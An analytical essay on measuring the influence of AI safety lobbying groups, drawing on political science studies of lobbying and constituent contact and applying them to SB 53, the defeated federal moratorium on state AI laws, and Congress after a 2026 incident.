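Groups can most easily count their own activity. In his appeal for money, Green-Lowe wrote that a staff averaging about six had produced 20 events, 46 press appearances and 14 research papers, besides the meetings with congressional aides. He called these "outputs" and kept them separate from "outcomes". He also admitted that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because offices find it easier to humor the group than to refuse.

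The better evidence from the Center for AI Policy was that senior aides and committee lawyers met its staff repeatedly and asked for their advice. Some offices invited the group to suggest text for the annual spending and defense bills, and it submitted 15 proposals. Like accepted edits, new cosponsors and borrowed wording, these are intermediate results. They show that somebody in Congress was listening, but they don't require an AI company to do anything.

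Even a successful campaign may do little to change how companies behave. One of SB 53's own sponsors told legislators that the bill mostly required what companies were already doing. If so, the sponsors could deserve full credit for the law and still have had only a small effect.

### Why most lobbying fails

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 federal issues from 1999 to 2002. The researchers chose the issues at random, conducted more than 300 interviews and collected data on over 1,200 interest groups, according to *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), an earlier paper on the same issues. After four years, policy hadn't changed on 58 of the issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27.

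Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time. These figures could understate the effect of money, because rich groups often face rich opponents or work alongside poor allies, and existing policy already reflects the victories of earlier lobbyists. Defenders of existing policy won on six of the seven issues where they had far more resources than their challengers.

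Baumgartner and colleagues found that the president mattered more than money in lobbying. They estimated that a side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting it within two years, but only 6% if the administration actively defended existing policy. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a federal AI safety law while Trump is president, although the 6% estimate relies on just 18 issues.

The Progressive Policy Institute objected that the success rate might have passed 50% if the study had run longer. This is plausible, since significant change occurred on ten more issues in the second two years. Most AI safety groups are only about four years old.

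*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) tried to measure the effect of lobbying spending on legislation. Kang tracked 538 energy proposals through the 2007–2008 Congress, including clauses that moved between bills, and found that 45 became law. Lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each proposal, so she estimated the amounts with a model that assumes companies keep spending until another dollar would return less than a dollar.

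Lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. A group lobbying alone would have needed to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. Companies still earned an average return of over 130%, because a typical proposal was worth more than $500 million to the groups it affected. A donor who thinks a safety law could prevent a catastrophe might use the same reasoning to justify a campaign that will probably fail.

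Kang's (2015) model left out environmental groups, which resemble AI safety groups more than oil companies do. In a blog post about her results, Kang also pointed out that lobbies may keep some policies off the agenda, an effect she hadn't measured.

A later study of the Waxman-Markey climate bill found a much larger effect. Lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. If the same is true of AI, a safety group would have to spend more than one dollar on lobbying to offset each dollar spent by a company that its bill would burden.

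### Experiments on briefings, phone calls and donations

Researchers can test one step of a campaign by assigning legislators or voters to it at random. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), ran four such experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. This is discouraging for groups that mainly offer expert briefings, though legislators who have never thought about AI may be easier to persuade than those who have already taken a side.

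Messages from constituents were more effective. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* reported that emails in favor of smoke-free workplaces raised New Hampshire legislators' support on important votes by about 20 percentage points. In Michigan, legislators who got at least one call from a constituent were 11–12% more likely to support a bill, according to *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015).

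*Writing your representatives* compares the two studies and notes that 65 calls seemed to work no better than 22, although the Michigan experiment was too small to settle this. A campaign with a limited number of volunteers might therefore do best to spread them over many districts. But both experiments took place in state legislatures, and a member of Congress who hears from thousands of people about AI may pay less attention to each one.

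Donations can help a group get a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment run with a political organization, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had donated to campaigns. The organization told a randomly chosen group of the offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew this. Among the other offices, only 2.4% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog.

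Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no such advantage for donors when they sent public records requests to cities in five states (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). Both results can be right, because a city generally has to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. Neither experiment tested whether donations change votes.

Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. One exception was the labor group Working America, which used early experiments to find persuadable voters and gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state (Kalla and Broockman 2017). The estimate also doesn't cover primaries, where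 voters can't choose by party and where the AI election networks spent most of their money.

### Tracing one outcome at a time

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) reports that few studies have connected lobbying to the final outcomes of bills, partly because few legislatures record which groups took a position on each bill. For a single law, researchers can instead use process tracing, in which they break a claim into steps and ask what evidence each step should have left.

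Suppose a group says its memo led a senator to add an audit requirement to a bill. If the senator drafted the requirement before the group wrote the memo, the claim is false. If the memo came first, that proves little by itself, but an email in which the senator's aide credits the memo would be strong evidence for the claim. Failing to find such an email would be much weaker evidence against it, since congressional offices rarely publish their emails. The researcher also has to test other explanations in the same way. Even a memo that led to the requirement wasn't necessary if the senator would soon have heard the same idea from someone else.

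### SB 53 after the veto

The sponsors of SB 53 were necessary if Senator Wiener would have dropped the bill without them, or if they won votes or the governor's signature when he couldn't have done so himself. Drafts, vote counts or testimony from the governor's staff could show this, but the public evidence shows only that the Secure AI Project's arguments reached legislators and that another sponsor supplied the plan for CalCompute.

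The main alternative explanation for California's law is that Wiener was already committed to passing one, since he introduced a new bill within months of the veto. The governor's expert report also gave Wiener a case for transparency rules that didn't depend on the sponsors. The sponsors probably had more influence on the law's content than on whether it passed.

Advocacy organizations may have contributed more by losing the campaign for SB 1047 in 2024. Without that bill and Governor Newsom's veto, there would probably have been no expert report to make the next bill easier for him to sign.

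### The 99–1 vote against the moratorium

The Senate's 99–1 vote to reject the ten-year ban on state AI laws doesn't show who persuaded senators. Better evidence would be an earlier count of their positions and accounts from senators who changed their minds after hearing from Encode or Americans for Responsible Innovation, but neither is public. Governors, child-safety groups and Senator Blackburn, who forced the vote, all had their own reasons to object, which could also explain the result. Most of this opposition would have existed without any AI safety group, though Encode may have helped to organize it.

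Stopping or diluting a law is also easier than passing one, as NDTV Profit notes, so the moratorium's defeat isn't very surprising. Keeping preemption out of the defense bill that December was more impressive because Trump had demanded preemption. In the 98-issue study, defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years, but only 29% if the administration was pushing for change. Those estimates come from a small sample, and safety groups again had many allies.

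### Congress after July 2026

Since the attack on Hugging Face, Congress has paid much more attention to AI safety but hasn't passed a safety law. If advocacy was necessary for this change, members of Congress whom advocacy groups briefed before the attack should have acted sooner than similar members who weren't briefed. Nobody has published such a comparison. CAIP's former staff could help make one because they know which offices they met, but the offices most willing to meet them may already have been the most worried.

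Some evidence suggests that advocacy mattered. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had convinced Representative Casar of the danger before July, and ControlAI advised on his bill to ban superintelligence. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act also predates OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure can't explain why they started work on it.

The timing of the wider change suggests that the incidents and public alarm caused it. CAIP held hundreds of meetings without getting anyone to introduce its model law, but after the attack, members of Congress were much more eager to meet advocates. Voters were also becoming more worried about AI, partly because of data centers. Advocates probably had more influence over which proposals were ready than over when Congress became interested.

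### What an additional law might cost

Suppose a group spends $2 million on a bill and raises its chance of passing from 30% to 35%. Donors who funded 20 such campaigns would spend $40 million and could expect seven bills to pass instead of six, so each additional law would cost $40 million on average. If the groups claimed credit for all seven, a donor who believed them would put the cost at less than $6 million per law.

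The result depends almost entirely on the assumed effect:

| Chance of passing with the $2 million campaign | Change from 30% | Cost per additional law |
|---|---|---|
| 30.8% | 0.8 points, the rate implied by Kang's $3 million estimate | $250 million |
| 31% | 1 point | $200 million |
| 35% | 5 points | $40 million |
| 40% | 10 points | $20 million |
| 28% | −2 points | No additional law, because the campaign does harm |

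Nobody has measured this effect for an AI safety campaign. Kang studied energy companies in an ordinary Congress, and a campaign just after an AI disaster might do much better. The calculation also assumes that all laws are equally valuable. Spending $40 million would be well worth it to pass a law that prevents a catastrophe, but not one that only requires what companies already do. A donor therefore also has to estimate how much the law would reduce the risk, which is even harder.

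### How funders judge the groups

Charity evaluators have much better evidence for some other causes. GiveWell, for example, can use randomized trials when it recommends a charity that distributes malaria nets. Funders of AI advocacy have to rely more on their opinion of a group's leaders, its reputation in Washington and its plans.

Former CAIP staff say that few funders refuse to support advocacy on principle, but that many set a very high bar for it. They estimate that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. Funders worry about partisanship, and also that one group could use up the little time congressional aides have for the subject. The second worry may be exaggerated, because a first meeting can also make the next one easier to get. Representative Bill Foster, for example, went to CAIP's demonstrations of AI risks and later attended other groups' events.

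Open Philanthropy has described its approach as "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the chance of a few very large successes. This is a reasonable way to fund lobbying, since most campaigns fail. But it also makes bad grants hard to recognize, because a useless group and a good group with bad luck may both fail to get a law passed.

A funder, unlike the public, could ask the aides who accepted CAIP's edits, in confidence, what they would have written without those edits. Their answers would be better evidence of CAIP's influence than a count of meetings.

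### Campaigns that rouse their opponents

A campaign can also backfire by prompting its opponents to organize. In the 98-issue study, the more resources one side had, the more the other side tended to have. The industry organized against both SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, and state bills helped opponents argue that companies needed protection from a patchwork of rules.

Companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably have lobbied against regulation even without the advocacy groups' campaigns, so their opposition doesn't show that the groups would have done better to stay quiet. The first attempt at federal preemption, a moratorium on state AI laws, failed in the Senate before either SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law. Those laws therefore can't have caused the attempt, although the bills and earlier campaigns may have contributed to it.

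The industry's campaign against Alex Bores in New York may also have backfired. Bores said that "their spending really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to HR NEWS. He lost the race, so he has an obvious reason to say this, but the race did help Public First raise money and cost Leading the Future a second donation from Greg Brockman.
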